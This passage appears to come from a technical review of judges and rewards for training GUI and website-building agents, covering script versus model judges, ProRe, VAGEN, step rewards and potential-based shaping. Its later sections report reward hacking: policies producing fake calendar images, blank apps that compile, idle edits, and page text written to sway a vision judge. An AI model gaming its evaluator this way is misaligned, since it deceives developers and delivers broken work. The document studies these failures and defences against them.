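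Step scores are less accurate when the goal is vague. With an instruction such as "make this slide look better", two people may disagree about whether a larger font helped. SeekJudge's prompt therefore includes separate ratings for how ambiguous the goal is and whether it is possible. Wan and colleagues leave both ratings out of the training reward because all attempts in a GRPO group share the same goal, so the ratings should be equal and can't help to rank the attempts. Ambiguity can still affect the reward, though, because the judge could interpret the instruction differently in two equally good attempts and give them different scores.

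### Scripts make mistakes too

Researchers often measure a judge against the benchmark's own scripts, but the scripts aren't always right. A script can read a hidden setting, but it accepts only the results its author thought of. Wan and colleagues mention drawing a picture as an extreme case, since no script can list all acceptable drawings. Scripts can also go out of date. If a task asks for the name of a company's chief executive, the answer stored in the script becomes wrong when the company appoints a new one.

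Wan and colleagues ran a Codex judge on about 1,000 attempts from OmniGUIRewardBench, which takes its labels from scripts. The judge and the script disagreed on 71 attempts. A person reviewed these without knowing which verdict came from which source, and sided with the judge on 48 and the script on 23. If the verdicts they agreed on were all correct, the script was wrong in about 5% of attempts and the judge in about 2%. The review would have missed any attempts that both got wrong.

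Scripts did much worse on AgentRewardBench, a set of human-labeled attempts at web tasks. Wan and colleagues cite a recall of 55.9% and a precision of 83.8%, which means the scripts rejected 44% of the attempts that people judged successful, and about one in six of the attempts they passed had failed.

Cui and colleagues found a similar problem in *OSWorld*, even in its corrected version. Among the UI-TARS-1.5-7B attempts that their judge VAGEN approved, the scripts passed 61.9%, while people passed 88.5%. The scripts passed 55.9% of all attempts by the stronger Claude agent, but the published precision and recall imply that people would have passed about 65%.

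Human verdicts can also be wrong, because people who only watch a recording may not notice that the program never saved a setting, which a script would catch. But scripts make errors too, so accuracy measured against them probably understates how good the better judges are. These errors also make outcome rewards from scripts noisy, although a script makes the same error each time an agent produces the same end state.

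### Letting the judge look for itself

A judge can find hidden state if it is able to use the software. After the agent in the photo example has finished, a second agent can open the gallery and count the new pictures. Dai and colleagues' system, ProRe, works this way:

1. A general language model reads the user's request and works out what should be true if the agent succeeded.
2. It turns this into a small task for an evaluator agent, such as finding the newly taken photos.
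3. The evaluator agent operates the phone and looks for the evidence.
4. It summarises the original attempt and its own findings as short claims.
5. The language model compares the claims, discards irrelevant ones and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

Checking whether a task was done is often easier than doing it. On AndroidWorld, the evaluator agent completed 66.7% of the checking tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, and 53.6% of the original tasks in an average of 14.7 steps. The gap is helpful but not huge, since a third of the checks still failed.

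Across attempts by three agents, ProRe's verdicts matched the scripts 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the recording. Here too, average accuracy can be misleading when successes are rare. One of the agents succeeded in only 7.9% of its attempts, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have been 92.1% accurate. On this agent, the older judges had accuracies of up to 93.9% but F1 scores of at most 25. ProRe reached 96.5% and an F1 of 66.7, so it was much better at recognising the few successes.

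The evaluator agent has to be good, though. In tests on one agent's attempts, accuracy was 88.8% without checking on the phone and 93.1% with the best evaluator. With two weaker evaluators it was 86.2% and 85.7%, which is worse than not checking. If an evaluator can't find the gallery, for example, the judge may conclude that there are no photos. Planning the checks may have helped too. Without the comparison of claims, accuracy was 91.4% with planned tasks and 89.5% with a simple rule in their place. Adding the comparison to the planned tasks raised accuracy to 93.1% and cut wrongly rejected successes from 6.9% to 3.4% of all attempts.

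### Starting with the cheapest evidence

Operating the phone or computer after every attempt takes time, and the screenshots are often enough. Cui and colleagues' judge, VAGEN, therefore gathers evidence in three stages. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, which leaves out the agent's plans and opinions because they might be wrong. If the result is still unclear, VAGEN retrieves particular earlier screenshots. It operates the device only if the screenshots aren't enough, by clicking through the software or running shell commands and Python code. In the autosave example, it could reopen the options dialog or read the settings file.

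On 361 *OSWorld* tasks, people judged the verdicts of three kinds of judge as follows:

| Judge, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Accuracy on the Claude agent (%) | Accuracy on UI-TARS-1.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last 15 screenshots | 83.7 | 86.7 |
| ProRe | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| VAGEN | 92.9 | 93.4 |

VAGEN's ability to act explains much of its lead. Measured against the scripts, its accuracy in judging the Claude agent was 83.1% with all its tools and 78.5% when it could only look at the recording. Removing the mouse and keyboard lowered accuracy to 79.4%, and removing the shell and Python lowered it to 82.0%. Removing access to earlier screenshots also lowered it, to 80.5%, and VAGEN then needed more steps.

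Training on more accurate verdicts may also produce better agents. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on about 6,000 synthetic tasks, using different judges for the outcome reward. The agent's success rate on *OSWorld* rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN as the judge and to 30.5% with ProRe. The gain from training is large, but the difference between the two judges is about one standard error.

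### Why this works for outcomes but not yet for steps

ProRe and VAGEN only judge whether the whole attempt succeeded. They inspect the phone or computer after the agent has finished, when changes to the device can no longer affect the attempt. Checking each action this way would be much harder, because the judge would have to inspect the device as it was after that action, and any click the judge made could change what the agent saw next.

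Snapshots would let the judge work on a copy, but Cui and colleagues point out that restoring a virtual machine is slow and takes a lot of storage. Replaying the actions is unreliable because the software may respond differently the second time. To check one outcome repeatedly without restoring the machine or replaying the actions, they forbid the judge to write or delete anything important. The same restriction could make checks during an attempt safer, but the judge could still leave the page changed or a dialog closed.

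The computation needed to check every step is another obstacle. VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to check one attempt by the Claude agent, which itself took 28.5 steps. If checking each step took as long, one attempt would require about 500 checking steps. Most checks of a single action would probably be shorter, and many wouldn't need the computer at all, but together they could still take more computation than running the agent several more times.

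Checking hidden state can show that LibreOffice stored an interval of five minutes, but it can't show that opening the Tools menu was a sensible first step, because that click doesn't change the program's settings.

This kind of judge is better suited to websites under construction. WebGen-Agent already sends a GUI agent through the site between edits, and the code can be restarted if the test leaves the site in a bad state. Its judge could also use VAGEN's other tools to read the booking database after pressing the button. A page that displays "Booking confirmed" without saving anything would then fail the interface test. This check would add one query per step.

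## When dense rewards mislead training

A judge can do well on a fixed test set and still be a poor source of rewards, because training changes the outputs it has to grade. Suppose that 2% of an untrained agent's hotel sites contain a picture of a calendar instead of a working one, and that the judge rates these sites above plain sites that work. If it grades everything else correctly, it is 98% accurate. But GRPO gives the sites with fake calendars positive advantages, so the agent produces more of them. If each round of training raises the ratio of these sites to other sites by half, they make up 54% of the total after ten rounds, and the same judge is then 46% accurate.

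Random errors are less dangerous because they don't depend on the page's content, so the policy can't produce more pages that trigger them, and their effect mostly averages out over many samples. A policy can learn to exploit an error only if the error recurs with something the policy writes or clicks and that pattern turns up during training. With five attempts per request, about one group in ten would contain a fake calendar at the start of training.

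### Rewarding quality instead of improvement

Step-GRPO rewards an edit for the quality of the site after it, even if the edit contributed nothing. In the earlier worked example, attempt A scored 3, 6 and 8, and attempt B scored 6 and 9. Suppose A now makes three more edits that only reword comments in the code, and the site scores 8 each time:

| Step | Score | Advantage from the score | Change in score | Advantage from the change |
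|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | −2.22 | +3 | +0.45 |
| A2 | 6 | −0.55 | +3 | +0.45 |
| A3 | 8 | +0.55 | +2 | −0.06 |
| A4, A5, A6 (idle) | 8 | +0.55 | 0 | −1.08 |
| B1 | 6 | −0.55 | +6 | +1.97 |
| B2 | 9 | +1.11 | +3 | +0.45 |

Each idle edit gets the same advantage as A3, even though A3 raised the score from 6 to 8. Weighting both attempts equally in the mean and standard deviation, so that A's extra steps count for less, would still leave the idle edits with a lower advantage of +0.48.

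WebGen-Agent limits this problem by ending the loop once a site passes the interface test. An idle edit keeps its points for function only if the agent requests another test, which the site may then pass. The agent can therefore idle only on a site that looks good but keeps failing the test, such as one with 5 points for appearance and 3 for function. A workflow with a fixed number of steps would not have this limit.

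Another remedy is to reward each action only once. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) trains agents that can call software tools directly as well as click through an interface. A tool call earns a bonus only if it succeeds, does more than read data, and doesn't repeat an earlier call with the same arguments. This works for tool calls because a program can detect an exact repeat, but it is less suited to code edits because two useless edits will rarely be identical.

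### Scoring the change

Rewarding the change in the score gives each idle edit an advantage of −1.08. Every site starts from nothing, so the changes in an attempt add up to its final score, and their average can't be negative. An idle edit changes the score by zero, so it can't get a positive advantage. This doesn't hold for an agent that modifies an existing site. If most edits damage the site, the average change is negative, and an idle edit gets a positive advantage.

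Scoring the change also penalises small improvements. The average change in the example is 2.1 points, so A3 gets a slightly negative advantage for improving the site by 2 points. Late improvements tend to be smaller than early ones, so an agent trained this way may learn to stop while the site still has faults.

The theory behind rewarding changes is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, such as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. When the agent moves from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, it receives an extra reward of

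$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

on top of the task's own reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every final state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for all attempts from the same starting point. They can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best. This holds even if the potential comes from a bad judge, so the guarantee would be very attractive for screenshot scores.

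The website example doesn't meet the conditions because it has no separate task reward and its final potential isn't zero. The changes in score add up to the judge's final score, which is 8 for A and 9 for B. Idle edits no longer raise the total, but any error in the final score is still part of the reward.

Even with a separate task reward, the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to standardised advantages for single steps, because it concerns the total reward from a step onwards, while Step-GRPO uses only the immediate reward. Suppose the agent reorganises the hotel site's code, which lowers the site's score from 6 to 4, and the next edit raises it to 9. The two changes, −2 and +5, add up to a gain of three points, but an advantage based only on the immediate change discourages the reorganisation that made the gain possible.

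Subtracting the mean also penalizes the agent for every step. In the table, A's changes add up to 8 over six steps and B's add up to 9 over two. After subtracting the mean of 2.125 from each step, A's total is −4.75 and B's is +4.75. Step-GRPO reduces this effect by averaging over each trajectory's tokens instead of summing, but a longer attempt still has a lower average change.

When all the sites in a group stay at the same quality, standardisation also magnifies judging errors, as it does with ordinary scores.

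### Moving credit within an attempt

*WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in progress without letting them outweigh the outcome. Its agent builds and modifies websites in attempts that took a median of 153 turns in the first stage of training. A separate verifier scores the finished site, and GRPO turns that score into an outcome advantage. The method then shifts credit between segments of the attempt, which begin and end where the system condenses the agent's conversation history.

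For most tasks, the progress $\Phi_k$ at segment $k$ is the weighted share of a checklist's expected content that appears on the pages the agent has most recently fetched from its own running site. With $K$ segments, the adjustment is

$$b_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K-2}\gamma^{\,j-k}\big(\gamma\Phi_{j+1} - \Phi_j\big), \qquad \hat{A}_k = \hat{A}_{\text{outcome}} + (b_k - \bar{b})$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.995 and $\bar{b}$ is the average of $b_k$ over the attempt's segments, weighted by their number of tokens. Dou and colleagues also cap each adjustment at 5 in either direction. Because the sum includes later progress, it can give the hotel site's reorganisation credit for the improvement that followed.

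The adjustments within an attempt cancel out, so the attempt's average advantage still depends only on the outcome. This makes weaknesses in the progress measure less harmful. For example, when the task is to reproduce a screenshot, the measure partly counts lines of code and component files. An agent could inflate it by writing useless code, but that would only move credit between parts of the attempt.

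However, the formula may credit the wrong segment. Apart from discounting, everything in the sum cancels except the last potential and the segment's own. Four equally long segments with potentials of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 would get adjustments of +0.375, +0.075, −0.225 and −0.225. This is sensible if each potential describes the start of its segment, because the last two segments then added nothing. But the paper also defines progress within a segment as $\Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1}$, which implies that each potential describes the end of its segment. In that case, the third segment raised progress from 0.5 to 0.8 but gets the same adjustment as the fourth, which added nothing.

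The method still did well in the experiments. On 66 multi-page projects from Vision2Web, a benchmark for building websites from visual designs, the trained agent averaged 62.4 for appearance and function. A version trained with equal credit for all segments of an attempt averaged 52.6. Nearly all of this difference comes from how many projects had a working delivery, since undelivered projects score zero. The full method delivered 80.3% of projects and the equal-credit version 66.7%, but among delivered projects their averages were similar, at 77.7 and 78.9 respectively. The gap in deliveries is nine projects, slightly less than two standard errors. The experiment didn't compare progress-based credit with rewards for the quality of each step, so it doesn't show which kind of step score is better.

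### Noisy scores for single lines of code

Scoring smaller units gives more detailed feedback but makes it harder to assign blame correctly. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write web apps with React, a popular library for building interfaces, and gives each token its own reward. This reward is the whole app's score plus penalties for faults on or near the token's line. If a judge gives a line the most severe penalty, −0.3, tokens on that line receive all of it, tokens one line away receive −0.225, and the penalty falls to zero four lines away.

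By default, the line penalties come from the compiler, a linter (a program that flags suspicious code) and a language model that reads the code. With these penalties, more than 80% of the apps compiled and rendered without errors by step 40, about 50 steps earlier than with GRPO. Yang and colleagues then added line penalties from a VLM that also saw a screenshot of the app. They measured how far the compile rate fell from its peak to the end of training:

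| How the VLM contributed | Fall in compile rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Score for the whole page only | 5.0 |
| Score and line penalties from one call, full weight | 23.6 |
| Score and line penalties from one call, weight 0.2 | 10.8 |
| Score from the image alone, line penalties from a second call | 2.0 |

A visual fault often isn't caused by a single line of code. Overlapping text in a booking form may result from a container defined a hundred lines earlier, so penalizing the form's lines would discourage correct code. In the one-call version, the VLM received the screenshot and the code together and was told to ignore the code while scoring. In the two-call version, the VLM scored the page before it received any code, and the second call couldn't change that score.

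The large fall at full weight is a clear warning, but the smaller differences are less certain, and the one between 2.0 and 5.0 points means little. Each result comes from one training run, and the paper doesn't state the weight used in the two-call version, so a low weight may explain part of its stability. The measure also starts from the highest of many noisy readings, which makes even a stable run appear to decline.

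Yang and colleagues recommend keeping line-level rewards small relative to the score for the whole output. They acknowledge that these rewards don't have the form that potential-based shaping requires, so they rely on a limit instead. If no line-level score is larger than $B$ and its weight is $w_s$, these scores can change an output's average reward by at most $w_s B$. When two outputs' overall scores differ by much more than that, incorrect line-level penalties can't give the worse output a higher average reward. But the penalties can still decide the ranking when all the outputs in a group have nearly the same overall score.

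Repeated judging can remove some noise. Dou and colleagues had their VLM grade the same screenshot several times and found a standard deviation of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the median of three grades reduced it to 0.019. If the errors were normally distributed, the median would reduce the spread by only about a third, so most of the noise probably came from occasional outliers. Repetition doesn't fix errors the judge makes every time, such as mistaking a picture of a calendar for a real one.

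GUI agents are another source of noise. In *InterWebCoder*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) used one to check pages during training on tasks from 102 websites. It succeeded in 65.8% of cases on average and took 214 seconds per page. Real faults in the pages may have caused some of the failures, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of the verdicts were wrong.

Consistent scores can be more useful than detailed ones. In a separate experiment on competition mathematics, Yang and colleagues found that a model barely improved when a judge scored each step of its solutions in isolation. When every step after the first error got a step score of zero instead, 9.6% of the model's single attempts were correct, compared with 6.6% for outcome-only GRPO. This rule would not suit website building, where the agent is supposed to find and repair its early mistakes.

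### Step rewards that point against the outcome

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between step rewards and the outcome. The agents handle airline customers' requests by calling tools, without seeing a screen. In the original reward design, an action that matched the reference solution earned 1, looking up information earned 0.3, and any other change to the database earned 0.1. Errors and repeated calls received small penalties.

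In failed attempts, the step rewards gave a lookup an advantage of about +0.05, but the outcome added about −0.87. Training therefore discouraged those lookups, although the reward was meant to encourage them. An agent can't cancel the right booking without looking it up, so this is the same problem as penalising the correct steps in an autosave attempt that ended with Cancel.

| Training | 30B model, success (%) | 4B model, success (%) |
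|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 63.8 |
| Outcome reward | 68.0 | 64.6 |
| Original step rewards | 54.0 | 57.3 |
| Recalibrated step rewards | 69.5 | 66.7 |

The paper's abstract attributes the poor results of the original step rewards to this conflict. In the paper's analysis of the 30B model, however, the conflict accounts for only 5% of the 14-point gap, while a lower learning rate accounts for 70% and step rewards that spread training over uninformative turns account for 25%. The runs also differed in length, with 60 training steps for the outcome reward and 187 for the step rewards. Another run with only an outcome reward, using plain GRPO for 480 steps, also ended at 54.0%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the step rewards themselves caused the decline.

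Modecrua and colleagues still offer a useful remedy, which is to set the reward for each kind of action according to how strongly it is associated with success. Across 5,952 attempts, lookups were about equally common in successes and failures (50.1% and 50.0%), so they lowered the reward for a lookup to 0. Database changes outside the reference solution were more common in failures, so they cut the reward for those from 0.1 to −0.1. They also reduced the weight of the separate outcome term to 0.3.

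The recalibrated rewards did much better than the original ones but only slightly better than the outcome reward. For the 30B model, they beat the outcome reward by 1.5 points, or three of 200 test conversations. For the 4B model, the paper reports a range of 59.1% to 66.7% for one recalibrated version and uses the top of that range as its headline result.

Developers could run the same check on a screenshot judge before training. If the judge scores clicks higher in failed attempts than in successful attempts at the same task, its scores are likely to mislead the policy. Hao and colleagues ran a simple version of this check when they compared StainFlow's average scores in successful and failed attempts. The check can't establish that an individual score is right, because a necessary step that appears in every attempt will have no association with success.

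Dense rewards can also mislead training because of how the advantage is computed from them. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) replaced the usual advantage for the whole trajectory with each turn's reward, without subtracting a group average. A 4B model's score on multi-turn tasks fell from 35.6 to 33.0. Without a baseline, a turn with a small positive reward gets reinforced even if most other turns were better. The paper calls the design naive, so the result is weak evidence about step rewards with a proper baseline.

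### Progress the agent can't reach

Step rewards are most attractive when every attempt fails, but they don't always help there. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, explain why by looking at how much rewards vary within a group. If a trajectory's reward is its outcome $O$ plus $\beta$ times a progress score $\Phi$, the variance within the group is

$$\text{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

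When all attempts fail, $O$ is the same for each, and only the middle term remains. If some autosave attempts reach the options dialog and others don't, their progress scores differ and the policy can learn from the group. If none gets past the open document, the progress scores are also equal, and the policy learns nothing.

Rewards need to vary for training to work, but variation isn't enough, because a judge that assigned random scores would also produce it. Li and Shi avoid this problem by using fixed rules that check the agent's actions.

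They also argue that software can detect bad actions more reliably than progress. A rule can detect a command that deletes files, but it can't easily measure whether the agent is getting closer to completing its task. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, penalties for destructive commands reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The agent succeeded in 9.7% of attempts with the penalties and 12.2% without them, a difference within the variation between the five training runs. With the penalties, it carried out about 13 productive actions per attempt instead of four, so it didn't avoid violations by becoming passive. For a phone agent, a similar rule could penalise deleting a contact without first opening the entry to check the name.

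With a penalty but no outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. Li and Shi therefore recommend penalising specific actions rather than a lack of progress. They also pair each penalty with a reward for the correct alternative and show the agent a few examples of correct behaviour at the start.

This advice also applies when edits are scored by how much they improve the site. An advantage of −1.08 for an idle edit penalizes lack of progress, but the agent can avoid the penalty either by making a better edit or by stopping early. A separate outcome reward would discourage the agent from stopping while the site is still faulty.

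### Attractive pages that don't work

A screenshot score can improve while the website gets worse, because appearance is only weakly related to function. In the *InterWebCoder* tests by Xiao and colleagues, sites by GPT-5.6-Luna scored 38.3 for appearance and 76.0 for function on Vision2Web, while sites by Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 50.0 for appearance and 36.0 for function. A reward based only on screenshots would have scored the Gemini sites higher.

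The two scores can also move in opposite directions during training. When the same researchers fine-tuned a 9B model on 1,736 example pages, its appearance score on Vision2Web rose from 28.9 to 32.5, while its functional score fell from 42.2 to 37.2. The same thing happened on a second benchmark. The functional decline came from imitating examples, not from exploiting a judge, but a judge that saw only screenshots would have missed it. The researchers then trained the model using GRPO with a reward that gave equal weight to automatic tests and visual similarity, which raised the scores to 37.5 for appearance and 59.3 for function.

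They also retrained the same 9B model with WebGen-Agent's method and tested it without WebGen-Agent's workflow. On the second benchmark, where the task is to copy interactive pages, its overall score fell from 24.7 to 17.7. They attribute the drop partly to errors by the GUI agent that supplied the rewards. But the method also includes fine-tuning, and the retrained model's functional score of 15.0 was close to the 15.8 that their own model reached after fine-tuning alone, so it's unclear from this result whether training on the GUI agent's scores caused the drop.

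Training with a reward that never tests the buttons can still produce sites that work better. For tasks that start from a written request, the verifier in *WebCoder* doesn't click anything. 60% of its quality score comes from checking the page's content, and the rest comes from a VLM that examines a screenshot. On a benchmark of 40 projects where a separate agent operated the finished sites, the functional score rose from 68.8 to 73.8 and the interaction score from 79.8 to 90.8. However, the model could already build mostly working sites before this training, and a longer run might have given it more opportunity to exploit the missing tests.

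These experiments show that appearance and function can diverge. None of them isolates the effect of step rewards, so they don't show whether scoring every edit makes the problem worse than scoring only the finished site.

Automatic code checks have the opposite weakness. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only what the compiler and linter could check, the compile rate rose to about 74%, but the model learned to write apps that appeared as blank pages. The code for one app, a crop-rotation planner, contained a heading, two input fields and then a string of meaningless words. It passed the compile check but displayed nothing. Adding a language model to read the code and judge whether it did the task removed this loophole.

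### Text that sways the judge

The policy also writes the text that a VLM reads when it grades a page. A hotel site can display "All rooms updated live" even if the listings never update. If such phrases raise the score, training will teach the policy to write them more often. Code comments could have the same effect on a judge that reads the source.

Yang and colleagues withheld the code from the VLM during scoring for this kind of reason. Telling the VLM to ignore the code may not be enough. Their one-call prompt did that but still supplied the code, and it was less stable than the two-call version, though they didn't measure how much the text had influenced the scores. Cui and colleagues found that a weaker agent's own account slightly lowered a judge's accuracy, but this evidence is also indirect because their agent wasn't training on that judge's scores at the time.

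The verifier in *WebCoder* examines only the application, so the agent's claims about its work cannot influence the score. However, the progress measure depends partly on matching the page text, and a page that listed the expected words without offering the functions would still earn credit. The checklist is hidden from the agent, but the user's request reveals much of what it contains.

A scripted interaction, as in WebVibe, depends less on such text. A search field labelled "Instant results" fails if the list doesn't change after a query. To test links between pages, Jiang and colleagues' script also presses the browser's Back button and checks that the earlier page returns.

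### Gates, separate judges and held-out checks

A gate prevents a high score in one area from making up for a basic failure in another. In *WebCoder*, the outcome reward is zero if the project doesn't build, has no page to open or doesn't render. The render gate in WebVibe also requires visible content, so it would reject the blank crop planner. Neither gate would catch a fake calendar, because a page with a fake calendar still renders normally.

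WebGen-Agent adds the scores for appearance and function, so a beautiful site where almost nothing works (5 + 1) gets the same 6 points as a plain site where about half the functions work (3 + 3). Multiplying the scores would be stricter, giving the first site 5 points and the second 9. But a page without an interface test currently gets 0 for function, so its product would be 0. The system would have to test every page that renders, or the agent would learn nothing from its early drafts.

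Evaluating with a different judge from the one used in training can reveal whether the policy has merely learned one model's preferences. Yang and colleagues trained with scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used Claude Opus 4.6 to compare the finished apps. Dou and colleagues used one GLM model for training and another for their main benchmark. Each pair of judges comes from one developer, so both judges may miss the same problems. A different kind of evidence is a stronger check. Yang and colleagues could see that the VLM's line penalties were doing harm from the compile rate, which doesn't depend on a vision model.

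Held-out checks are tests that never contribute to the reward. Dou and colleagues' benchmark has 1,125 of them for its 40 projects, all hidden from the agent. One checks that booking three particular sessions produces a subtotal of £740 with the correct discount. Others check that a later change hasn't broken an earlier function or brought back content the user wanted removed. A requirement counts as satisfied only if every check for it gets the highest grade.

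Developers can run such checks on saved versions of the policy throughout training. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out results fall, developers can return to an earlier version. Scripts are fast enough for frequent checks. In the *InterWebCoder* experiments, computing a reward took 2.1 seconds per page with scripts and 130 seconds with WebGen-Agent's screenshots and GUI agent.

Testing on new tasks isn't enough if the same judge grades them. Dou and colleagues tracked their agent on 28 fixed tasks, where its score rose from 0.346 to 0.575. Because the tasks were fixed, the rise can't be explained by the agent getting easier ones later in training. But if the judge overrates fake calendars, it will overrate them on those tasks as well, and scores will rise both in training and on the fixed tasks. Held-out results need a check independent of the judge, such as a script that tries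 to book a room and then looks for the booking in the database. Once developers add that script to the reward, the policy can start to exploit its gaps too, and they need a new check to monitor training.
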